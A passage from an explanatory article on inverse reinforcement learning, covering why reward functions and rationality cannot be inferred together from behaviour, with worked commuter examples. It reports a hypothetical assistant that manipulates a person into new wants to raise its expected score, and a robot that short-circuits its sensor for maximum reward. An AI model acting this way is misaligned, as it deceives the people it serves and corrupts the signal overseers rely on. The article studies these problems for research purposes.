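| The same, with a reward that depends only on the state | A constant, if the states are well enough connected |
| Boltzmann choice with hyperbolic discounting | An altered kind of shaping, which can change the best policy |

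Adding a constant to the reward at every step makes no difference if the task never ends or always takes the same number of steps. If a person can end the task early, however, an extra point per step gives them a reason to prolong it.

### When the leftover ambiguity does harm

Potential shaping does no harm if the environment stays the same or if the reward changes by a known amount. For example, if a new road toll bothers the commuter as much as three extra minutes, she drives on 50% of mornings, whether she enjoys the drive or wants the car in the evening.

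But suppose her employer buys cars for staff to borrow after work. If she enjoys driving, she still drives on 70% of mornings. If she only wanted a car in the evening, she can now take the train and borrow one after work, so she drives on 36% of mornings. The two reward functions fitted the old data equally well but give very different predictions here.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping a reward preserves the best policy in every environment, while Rawat and Rust warn that shaped rewards stop being equivalent when the transition probabilities change. These results seem to contradict each other because they differ in what the observer attaches the reward to.

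In the two-state example, suppose the action "go" leads from A to B through a door. A woman in A gets a reward of 1 each time she stays there and nothing for anything else, so she stays. After shaping, going to B gives her a reward of 9, but she still stays, because being in B would later bring a penalty of 10. Now the door jams, and "go" leaves her in A. If the observer recorded the 9 as a reward for moving from A to B, the model correctly predicts that she will stay, because she can no longer earn it. If the observer recorded it as a reward for choosing "go" in state A, the model predicts that she will keep choosing "go" forever, receiving 9 each time.

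Most methods infer a reward of the second kind, R(s, a). Writing it as R(s, a, s′) doesn't solve the problem, because behaviour depends only on the average over the next states. This is part of the extra structure that Skalse and Abate found by letting the reward depend on where an action leads. For example, the commuter's drive has an average reward of −42 whether a clear road is worth −30 and a jam −90, or a clear road is worth −25 and a jam −110. If jams become three times as common, the average falls to −66 under the first reward function and −76 under the second.

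Some predictions about new situations are still safe. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who identify classes of such predictions, so an observer can sometimes check whether a question has a single answer before trying to recover the reward.

### Watching in two environments

The observer could also learn why the commuter drives by watching what she does once the employer's new cars arrive. If she still drives on 70% of mornings, she enjoys the drive, and if she drops to 36%, she wanted the car for the evening. Watching a twin with the same tastes who never thinks beyond arriving at work would be equally informative, because the twin drives on 70% of mornings if the drive is pleasant and on 36% if it isn't.

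Cao and colleagues turned both ideas into a theorem. Suppose that two demonstrators have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities, and write γ̃, π̃ and ṽ for the second one's discount factor, policy and state values. Their formula for R must give the same answer for both, so for every state and action

(1/β) log( π(a | s) / π̃(a | s) ) = γE[v(s′)] − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] − v(s) + ṽ(s)

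where Ẽ averages over the second demonstrator's transitions. With 10 states and 5 actions, that makes 50 linear equations in 20 unknowns. If the two situations differ enough, the equations determine the reward except for a constant.

The two situations don't always differ enough to determine the reward. If no action affects what happens next, a long-sighted demonstrator behaves exactly like a short-sighted one, and the second set of choices adds no information about the reward. When the two situations are nearly alike, the equations have a unique solution, but small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

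Cao and colleagues illustrated this in 2021 with a simulated problem of that size, using exact policies rather than samples. They first fitted a reward to one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random guesses. Every attempt reproduced the policy almost perfectly but produced a wrong reward. When they added a second policy with a discount factor of 0.25, all six attempts came close to the true reward, apart from a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

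Changing the environment can also reveal how strong an optimal demonstrator's preference is. Amin and Singh (2016) showed that observing such a demonstrator in suitably chosen environments identifies a reward that depends only on the state, up to an additive constant and a positive factor. If the commuter always chose the better option and her pleasure in driving was worth five minutes, then as the drive got longer, she would switch to the train once the average drive took more than 45 minutes.

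The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the reward stays the same. Two people with different discount factors rarely have the same tastes, and a new environment may change what a person enjoys.

### Watching someone run out of time

A deadline can have much the same effect as a second discount factor. On the last step there is no future to consider, so the demonstrator's choices depend only on immediate rewards. One step earlier, they also depend on the rewards of the last step. If the commuter has to return her car when she reaches work on the last day of its lease, she can't be driving that morning in order to have the car in the evening.

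Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) studied this case for environments without randomness, assuming that the reward doesn't change over time and that nothing has value after the deadline. Under these assumptions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the demonstrator could reach every state in the same number of steps. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random environments and any known final reward, though the demonstrator then needs a sufficiently varied choice of actions. The observer also has to watch many attempts, because each attempt shows only one choice at each distance from the deadline.

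To see why the number of steps matters, suppose someone spends every night at home and every day at work, whatever she chooses. The observer could add 10 to the reward for each night and subtract 10/γ from the reward for the day after without changing her behaviour. The observer therefore can't tell from her choices how much she likes home compared with work. The problem disappears if she can sometimes break this alternation. In an example by Cao and colleagues, a person can return to the starting state in either two steps or three, and a deadline seven steps away is enough to identify the reward.

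### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists ran into the same problem with dynamic discrete choice, their random-utility model for sequences of decisions. It gives the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy, so the same parts of the reward cannot be recovered. Rawat and Rust credit this negative result to Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others. The usual remedy, which Kang associates with Magnac and Thesmar, is to assume that the observer already knows the reward for one "anchor" action in every state.

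Knowing the reward of one action in each state is enough to determine the missing values v(s). Substituting these rewards into the formula for R gives one equation per state, and when γ is below 1 the equations have a single solution. If the commuter's train is worth −40 because it takes 40 minutes, then v(home) = −40 − ln(0.3)/0.28, or about −35.7, and the car must be worth about −37. Since the drive takes 42 minutes on average, her pleasure in driving is worth about five minutes of travel time.

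The whole result depends on the anchor. Perhaps the commuter gets no pleasure from driving and dislikes crowded trains. Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the observer knows the average reward of some policy in every state, with the average set to zero. For the commuter, the assumption could be that tossing a coin between car and train would give −41 on average. Each assumption fits her behaviour perfectly, but they give different predictions for a day when a strike stops the trains and her only alternative to driving is a 44-minute bicycle ride, which she neither likes nor dislikes.

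| What the observer fixes | Pleasure in driving | Dislike of the train | Predicted chance that she drives during the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train is worth −40 | 5 minutes | None | 88% |
| Car and train average −41 | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 78% |
| The car is worth −42 | None | 5 minutes | 64% |

Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", though it is more convincing when a person can walk away. They describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serial fiction and can stop at any chapter. Lee and colleagues assume that stopping is worth zero and that nothing follows it, which lets them separate enjoyment of the next chapter from curiosity about later ones. Their model predicts that a publisher would earn more by giving away the weaker chapters and charging for the most gripping ones. But the value of stopping depends on what else a reader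 could do, so it may differ for someone with a better book at hand.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues (2025) use anchor actions in a method that fits values with neural networks and needs no model of the transitions. They also assume that the networks can represent the true values. They point out that methods that only match the demonstrator's behaviour give no reliable information about the states and actions she avoids, which may be the ones that matter in a new environment.

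### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another restriction is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Potential shaping usually violates this assumption, because different actions lead to states with different potentials. The shaped reward stays independent of the action only if any two states that a person can choose between have the same potential. If a chain of such choices connects all the states, all the potentials are equal and the reward is determined up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved this for environments without randomness and for random ones with enough different actions.

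Fu and colleagues (2018) built the idea into adversarial IRL by splitting the learned function into a reward g and a shaping term h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Fu and colleagues trained their method on a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. Rawat and Rust report that a robot that had only learned to imitate then failed completely, while one that used the inferred reward developed a new way of crawling. Fu and colleagues' proof that the inferred reward, g, is the true reward up to a constant covers only environments without randomness.

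Unlike the general Boltzmann model, this restriction can be contradicted by observed behaviour. Few policies are consistent with a reward that ignores actions, so an observer may find that no such reward fits. Rawat and Rust think the assumption rarely holds in economics, where people usually care about what they do as well as where it leads. For example, the reward could not include any pleasure in driving unless "in the car" counted as a separate state.

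### Assuming that the reward is simple

The problem gets worse if the reward can change over time. An observer could explain any sequence of commutes by supposing that the commuter's tastes change every morning. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the possibilities by assuming that changes are rare. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, keeping each reward for as long as it can explain the policy before switching to a new one. They prove that it always finds the smallest possible number of changes and runs in a reasonable time.

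Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards made from a small number of features, such as travel time and comfort, whose weights vary over time. The observer doesn't know the features in advance and looks for the fewest that could explain the behaviour. This means finding a table of rewards with the lowest possible rank. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they solve an easier approximation.

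Both approaches still assume maximum causal entropy and known transitions. Finding the fewest changes also doesn't make the reward unique, since several rewards may fit each period and the algorithm picks one. If the commuter's tastes change often, the explanation with the fewest changes will be wrong.

### What the observer must know beforehand

All these results assume that much of the planner is already known. Unless the observer knows β, or the size of the random shocks in the economists' version, rewards can be recovered only up to a scale factor. The observer also has to know the discount factor and, most importantly, what the demonstrator believes about the consequences of her actions. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that her beliefs match the true transition probabilities, and then estimate those probabilities from data.

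In a problem with 10 states and 5 actions, the policy gives the observer 40 numbers from which to infer 50 rewards. The demonstrator's beliefs add 450 independent probabilities, so an observer who had to infer them as well would have little hope without further assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a case in which the observer can assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a professional tennis player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, restricted the form of the players' beliefs, and inferred what they believe about their own serves.

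The discount factor is sometimes identifiable. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed how to recover it under rational expectations, given certain restrictions on the reward. Yao and colleagues (2024) recovered both the discount factor and the reward from experts who plan over different horizons. But neither result helps with people who don't discount exponentially.

### Demonstrators who change their plans

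With exponential discounting, the ambiguity in the reward due to potential shaping doesn't affect which policy is best in the same environment. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that this is not true for hyperbolic discounting, which many psychologists consider a better description of how people discount.

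In their example, someone can join a gym, for a reward of −1. Once she has joined, she can go home, for a reward of 0, or exercise, for a reward of −16 followed by 30 one step later. If a reward d steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + d), joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she would like to do both. But once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive planner joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't join. A resolute planner, the third type that Skalse and Abate consider, joins and exercises as originally planned.

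They prove that Boltzmann versions of the naive and sophisticated planners determine the reward up to altered forms of potential shaping. In the gym example, suppose we subtract 30 from both of her options after joining and add 15 to the reward for joining. Her choice after joining stays the same, because both options have changed equally. Her choice at the start also stays the same, because she gives half weight to a reward one step away, so the 30 subtracted later counts as 15 and cancels the 15 added. Naive and sophisticated planners therefore make the same choices as before, including the same mistakes.

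Now suppose an assistant wants to help her plan consistently and uses exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. Under the original reward, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so she should do it. Under the altered reward, it is worth 14 − 41.4 + 24.3 = −3.1, so she should stay away. The assistant cannot work out which advice is right from her behaviour at this gym, however long it observes her.

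Skalse and Abate show that this happens in nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps. For any true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the person's discount for the first step equals γ. Even when it does, the same problem occurs in some environments if the discounts for later steps differ from exponential ones. The assistant can therefore know exactly how she discounts and still be unable to work out what she would do if she discounted consistently.

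## Can reward and rationality be inferred together from behaviour alone?

An observer who knows the commuter's planner can recover her reward function up to potential shaping, and sometimes more exactly. Without knowing the planner, the observer can't infer both from behaviour alone, no matter how long they watch her or in how many different situations. For every planner and reward function that together fit what she does, other pairs fit equally well, and some of them imply that she should do the opposite.

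### Keen and careless, or lukewarm and careful

The Boltzmann formula uses β and the action values only as a product, so multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This also holds for sequential choices, because the same change multiplies every value in the soft Bellman equation by ten. Under this model, behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish someone who cares a great deal about everything and chooses carelessly from someone who cares little and chooses carefully.

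Watching a demonstrator in a second environment can remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping, but it doesn't help an observer infer reward and rationality together. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which an observer learns the most from each demonstration. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives tested, but it assumes that the observer knows how noisy the demonstrator is. If the assumed noise level is wrong, the method's guarantees hold only with an additional error.

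Not knowing the scale of the reward is usually harmless when deciding for one person, but it matters when comparing people. Suppose two colleagues make identical choices about travel, and their employer has one spare seat on a shuttle that would save either of them ten minutes a day. One of them may mind a lost minute ten times as much as the other, but the employer cannot tell which from any record of their journeys.

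It also matters whether a person is more careful about some choices than others. Suppose the commuter picks soup over salad on 70% of days, just as she picks the car over the train. If she is equally careful about both choices, she gains as much from having soup instead of salad as from taking the car instead of the train. If she is half as careful about lunch, her gain from the soup is twice what an observer who assumes equal care would infer. To find out how careful she is about lunch relative to travel, the observer would have to see her choose whether to give up travel time for soup.

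### Four commuters who drive on 70% of mornings

Measuring rewards in minutes of travel fixes the scale for one person, but very different explanations of her commute remain possible. All four women in this table drive on 70% of mornings.

| Account of the commuter | β per minute | Today | Drive always takes 42 minutes | Jams last 190 minutes instead of 90 | Better option for her today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
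| Enjoys driving by the equivalent of 10.5 minutes | 0.1 | 70% | 70% | 24% | Car |
| Likes risk (λ = 0.05) | 0.146 | 70% | 43% | 69% | Car |
| Cares only about time and believes that jams happen on 10% of mornings | 0.212 | 70% | 40% | 22% | Train |
| Wants long journeys, dislikes driving and tends to pick the worse option | −0.1 | 70% | 70% | 24% | Train |

The observer can separate the first three accounts by changing the journey. The fourth is the first with the signs of β and every reward reversed. Each minute of travel is a benefit, and driving is as unpleasant as losing 10.5 minutes of travel, so the car is worth 31.5 and the train 40. Since her β is negative, she usually takes the car. The two minus signs cancel wherever β multiplies a value, so the first and fourth accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation. An assistant that believed the first account would book the car,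 while one that believed the fourth would book the train and would prefer a slower one.

An observer can exclude the fourth woman by assuming that β is positive. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, but nothing in her behaviour supports it.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem extends far beyond the Boltzmann formula. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows the environment and the demonstrator's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible state. Watching her longer would add nothing. Their policies are deterministic, but this is hardly a restriction, because a state can include her history or the result of a die roll. For simplicity, suppose the commuter drives on the same seven of the ten working mornings in every fortnight.

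Their first theorem has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For every planner and every policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. The first part holds because p can be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The second part is true by definition.

The commuter's behaviour over the fortnight is therefore compatible with wanting to save time, wanting to waste it or wanting something unrelated to time. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it means that an observer who learns anything about her goals must have assumed something about her planner.

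Armstrong and Mindermann ask how badly an assistant could do if it acted on the wrong reward function. They take their answer from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that learn from a faulty reward signal. In one of its examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the wrong reading is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

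The proof pairs every possible reward function with its mirror image. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every true reward function R and pattern of faults, the reward function 1 − R with a different pattern of faults gives the robot exactly the same readings, so the robot behaves the same way in both cases. Let M be the average reward per step of the best policy under R, m that of the worst, and g that of the robot. Its regret is M − g if R is true. Under the mirror image, the best policy earns 1 − m and the robot earns 1 − g, so its regret is g − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of it. If the observer picks the case in which M − m is largest, this gives

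worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the unknown planner takes the place of the faulty sensor. Suppose an assistant books the commuter's travel without knowing whether she values the car at 1 and the train at 0, or the reverse. If it always books the car, its regret could be 1. If it tosses a coin every morning, its expected regret is ½ whichever she prefers, and no policy can guarantee less.

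This bound allows for every reward function, including absurd ones. A sensible observer would start with a prior that gives absurd explanations little weight, and the usual choice is a prior that favours simplicity. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 NeurIPS submission thought that the regret bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem, and that the important contribution was the argument that simplicity doesn't solve the problem.

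### Explanations that explain nothing

That argument starts with some useless pairs of planners and rewards, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. Every policy has all three.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the commuter | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows her policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
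| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does | Keep her habits exactly as they are |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does | Stop her from doing any of it |

An observer who accepts either of the first two will never find that the person being observed has made a mistake, while one who accepts the third will find that everything that person does is a mistake.

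The correct explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p with the reward function −R produces the same policy as p with R, because the two negations cancel. If the commuter actually wants to save time and underestimates jams, the opposite explanation is that she wants to lose time and reliably fails to do so.

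### Why simplicity doesn't remove them

Occam's razor is the rule that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure something's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A very short program can produce a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a program that produces the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly have to list them. A typical simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit in its shortest program.

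A prior of this kind often makes inference possible. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, but if the points lie on a straight line, the line has a much shorter description than nearly all the other curves, so the prior favours it. One might hope that the prior would likewise favour "she wants to save time but underestimates jams" over the degenerate pairs.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out degenerate ones, because a few instructions can turn any explanation of a person's behaviour into a degenerate one. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π. One degenerate pair combines a planner that always returns π with a reward of zero. The greedy pair combines a reward of 1 for following π with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. That planner takes only a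 short loop in most programming languages. Negating both parts of the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy one.

How many instructions this takes depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions, including the one that negates any planner and its reward function, lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits. If K is the length of the shortest program in such a language, then

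K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

This is their Proposition 7. The proof applies the conversions to the simplest pair that fits. Proposition 8 is that K(−p, −R) and K(p, R) differ by at most c, because negating a pair adds at most c bits and negating it again restores the original.

How much these propositions matter depends on c. If c is 10, a prior that halves the weight for every bit can favour the right explanation over a degenerate one by at most 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. More data cannot raise that limit, because both explanations fit perfectly. If c is 100, the limit is so high that it hardly matters. The same reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission complained that it gave no upper bound for c, and pointed out that the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with c.

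That is a reasonable complaint about Proposition 7, but it has less force against the mirror image, where the conversion only requires replacing "highest" with "lowest" in the planner and reversing the signs in the reward function. The reversed version might not even be longer. For example, a program that scores journeys by minutes saved is no simpler than one that scores them by minutes lost.

### Is the sensible explanation more complicated?

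Propositions 7 and 8 are proven, but neither implies that a degenerate explanation is simpler than the sensible one. The shortest program for the commuter's behaviour may work by calculating what someone with her goals, beliefs and limitations would do. If so, each degenerate pair would need that whole program plus a few more instructions, so the sensible explanation would be the simplest by a small margin.

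Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the sensible explanation of behaviour is not close to the simplest one that fits. They call an explanation sensible if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They can't define this precisely, because a precise definition would come close to solving the original problem.

One of their arguments is that human biases are very complicated. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible explanation has to specify how large this effect is for each kind of product and each person, and do the same for every other bias. The indifferent and greedy pairs contain no such information, because under both of them her regret is zero everywhere.

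This shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but so is any complete description of what a person would do in every situation. The more important claim is that the explanation needs information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with evidence that people interpret the same behaviour differently. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If competent judges disagree about which parts of the same behaviour reflect goals and which are mistakes, choosing between their explanations requires information beyond the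 behaviour.

Choosing between explanations may not take much information, however. If a short program could list a thousand acceptable explanations of the commuter's behaviour, ten more bits would be enough to pick one. Nobody knows of such a program, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as further evidence, since philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality. But most of them weren't looking for short computer programs, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

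A theorem in the submitted version of the paper assumed that the sensible explanation needs this extra information. The reviewer who complained about the constant also called this assumption strong and unjustified, but the authors' reply persuaded the reviewer that it was plausible.

The argument depends heavily on the conjecture, as a comparison with physics shows. In physics, laws and starting conditions together produce the history of the universe, much as a planner and a reward function produce a policy. Physical theories can also be degenerate, for example an empty starting state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Yet preferring simple theories seems to work well in physics, so the existence of degenerate explanations that are nearly as simple isn't enough to show that simplicity fails.

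The mirror image of the commuter's model, with both signs reversed, would lead an assistant to do the opposite when helping her get to work. In physics, reversing two signs that cancel is harmless, because an engineer using the theory would still build a bridge the same way.

### Attempts to rule out the bad explanations

Any explanation can be written as a single symbol in some programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in a language designed around the sensible explanation. People may think in something like such a language, since they usually find it easy to see that a friend wants to be on time but is very bad at leaving the house. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with other social skills, which feel simple but are extremely hard to program. However, choosing a language because it makes human explanations short already involves an assumption about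 people.

**Counting computation time.** The greedy pair is slow because its planner has to check the reward of every action to find the highest, and each check means working out the commuter's policy again. A prior could penalise this by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. But the indifferent planner isn't slow, because it ignores the reward and works out the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the greedy pair avoids the slowdown if its planner can read the program that computes the reward, since the planner can then recognise a reward for following π and simply run π.

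Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in half of all states and greedy in the rest. None of these results shows that the sensible explanation would rank below a degenerate one if the complexity measure included running time. That depends on whether the quickest short program for a person's behaviour involves her goals.

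Suppose her employer offers the commuter £20 for every train journey, and she stops driving. This does not refute the indifferent planner, according to which she would travel the same way whatever she wanted, because the offer changes her situation but not her reward function. Her policy already specifies what she does in every situation, including this one, and the indifferent planner returns that whole policy. To refute it, an experimenter would have to change what she wants while keeping her circumstances the same, and would have to know what she wants to confirm that it had changed.

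The offer is more useful when the observer has only a limited record of her journeys. The hypothesis that she likes money predicts how she will respond to it, which a list of past journeys can't do. But the observer gains only a better estimate of her policy, and once the policy is complete, the indifferent planner fits it again.

Armstrong and Mindermann stress that watching a demonstrator in more environments helps identify her reward if she is optimal, but not if her planner is unknown. The negated planner −p with the negated reward −R gives, by definition, the same policy as planner p with reward R in every environment.

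In the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier post by Armstrong, one reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich rather than stabbing himself. That choice seems enough to reject both the negated reward and the zero reward. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but that a huge number of other wrong ones remain. In his view, anyone who adds enough examples to exclude them all ends up specifying the right reward function by hand.

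Armstrong and the reader didn't settle this. The reader thought a moderately large set of examples might generalise, as it does elsewhere in machine learning, but Armstrong said he would need to see the constraints written out before he had any confidence in them. They agreed that the constraints have to come from somewhere other than the policy. The judgement that stabbing oneself is worse than making a sandwich is already a judgement about what people want.

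Another reader suggested looking for a simple reward function that the planner is good at achieving, then noticed that this tends to pick out things people want only as a means to something else. For example, someone who works long hours to support her children would appear to want money for its own sake.

A comment on the forum post *Reward learning summary* proposes scoring each planner by the average reward it would earn across randomly chosen reward functions, with simpler ones more likely to be chosen. Planners with higher scores get more weight, on the grounds that evolution is more likely to produce them. This breaks the symmetry between the mirror images, because a planner that reliably picks the worst option scores terribly. But a perfect planner scores highest, and any policy is optimal under some reward function. Unless the prior also penalises complicated rewards heavily enough,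 the observer will conclude that the commuter never makes mistakes and that every bias is something she wants.

### Trading beliefs against rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite rewards fit the same behaviour even though both planners are sensible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

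She may want to win the money and judge from the odds that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet in both cases she acts rationally on her beliefs. Seeing her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would help, but only because the observer would then know what she believes.

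The commuter's beliefs and rewards can be traded in the same way. When someone averages over uncertain outcomes, each outcome contributes its probability times its reward, and her choices depend on the sum:

value of driving = P(clear road) × R(clear road) + P(jam) × R(jam)

If she believes jams happen on 10% of mornings and counts every minute equally, the value is 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × (−90) = −36. Now suppose she knows the true figure is 20%. Compared with a minute on the train, she minds a minute in a jam half as much, because she can listen to the radio, and a minute on a clear road an eighth more. The value is then 0.8 × (−33.75) + 0.2 × (−45), which is also −36.

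Since each term is the same in both accounts, making the train faster, the clear road slower or the jams longer has the same effect on both women. Giving them the true odds might let an observer tell them apart, but the observer would have to assume that the first woman believed them. If she kept driving, she might already have known the odds, or she might not trust the source.

### When someone else changes her behaviour

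In his earlier post, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until someone flips the switch again. The machine may want to press the first button, so flipping the switch stops it from doing what it wants. It may want to press the second, so flipping the switch lets it do what it wants. Or flipping the switch may change what it wants. Armstrong compares these possibilities, in order, to coercive brain surgery, release from annoying social obligations and a change in what gives someone pleasure. We can't tell which description is right even though we know everything about how the machine works.

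An assistant that is uncertain what a person wants could score higher by manipulating her. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that is nearly sure what a person wants but assigns a small probability to her truly wanting whatever it persuades her to want. Suppose her own choices achieve 60% of the best possible result. The assistant could persuade her to pursue something that is easy to satisfy completely, but this would reduce her original score to 59%. If it puts the chance that the new want is genuine at 5%, its expected score for manipulating her is 0.95 × 0.59 + 0.05 × 1, or about 61%. This is higher than 60%, so the assistant manipulates her even though it thinks the new want is probably not genuine.

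### Better predictions don't separate goals from mistakes

Christiano had raised the same worry in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable description of roughly what that person wants, and he thought it was wide open.

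Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", because a machine that follows a perfectly accurate model of a person copies her mistakes too. To do better than she does, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour to discard. Greater accuracy, which makes a model better in most of machine learning, doesn't provide that knowledge.

He accepts that simple error models work in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Cognitive science might eventually answer the question, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. The most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is probably reproductive success, which most people would not want a machine to pursue for them.

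Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is, treating behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison needs some care, because what the commuter wants seems to be a fact about her. The "ought" comes in when an observer calls one of her choices a mistake. This means she should have chosen differently by her own standards, which the observer can't read directly from her choices.

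The philosopher Donald Davidson dealt with a similar circularity in interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We can't tell what her sentences mean without knowing what she believes, and vice versa. His solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that she is mostly right and mostly consistent, by our standards. An observer who assumes that the commuter is roughly sensible does much the same, and so rules out the explanation that she wants long journeys and keeps failing to get them. But an observer who assumes that she is right about everything must also conclude that she never needs help.

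Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative assumptions. They think that people must share some of them, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Knowing the goal and still failing to predict

Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can also prevent an observer from predicting its behaviour, even when the observer knows its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that always picks the option it expects to be best. The observer knows the system's goal and sees its decisions and their results. The system also correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. Only its world model, its picture of what causes what, is hidden from the observer.

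In one example, a system chooses between two treatments. The first gives a good result for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, so the system chooses the second. Blood pressure also affects the results, and 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. The system then has to treat people who all take another drug that gives them healthy blood pressure.

Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that exactly fit everything the observer has seen. In one, the first treatment now works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system uses, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

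They also prove when an observer can rule out a decision. The observed results show what happens to the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was healthy anyway, because the new drug makes no difference to them. The other 60% could all do well or all do badly, so the second treatment could succeed for 40% to 100% of patients, and the first for 20% to 80%. Since these ranges overlap, a competent system might choose either treatment. If one treatment's worst possible result were better than the other's best, the observer could be sure that the system would avoid the worse one. The observer is more likely to be able to rule out a treatment when the new situation resembles cases that were already common.

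## How wrong are the inferred rewards when the model is wrong?

Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an observer would conclude about how much someone cares about a tedious paper if she has nine days to write it, puts it off for eight and finishes on the last. She loses 1 point for writing and gains R points for finishing, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay, so an ideal planner would write the paper on the first day or not at all. The observer assumes that she plans ideally apart from some Boltzmann noise, and infers R and the amount of noise together. After six days, the observer is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finishes it, the estimate of R returns to roughly where it was at the start.

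A simplified version shows why. Suppose she must be either careful or so noisy that she decides by coin toss every day. A careful person who cares would have written the paper on day one. A careful person who doesn't care waits six times with probability near 1, and a coin-tosser does so with probability 1/64, so the observer decides that she doesn't care. By the ninth day her behaviour fits neither careful person, which leaves only the coin-tosser. A coin-tosser would behave the same way whatever R was, so the observer has learned nothing about R in nine days.

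Steinhardt and Evans also tried an observer who allowed for hyperbolic discounting. This observer never became confident that she didn't care, because people who discount hyperbolically can care a great deal and still keep putting things off.

More data don't correct this kind of mistake. When an observer compares two hypotheses, A and B, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of choices n:

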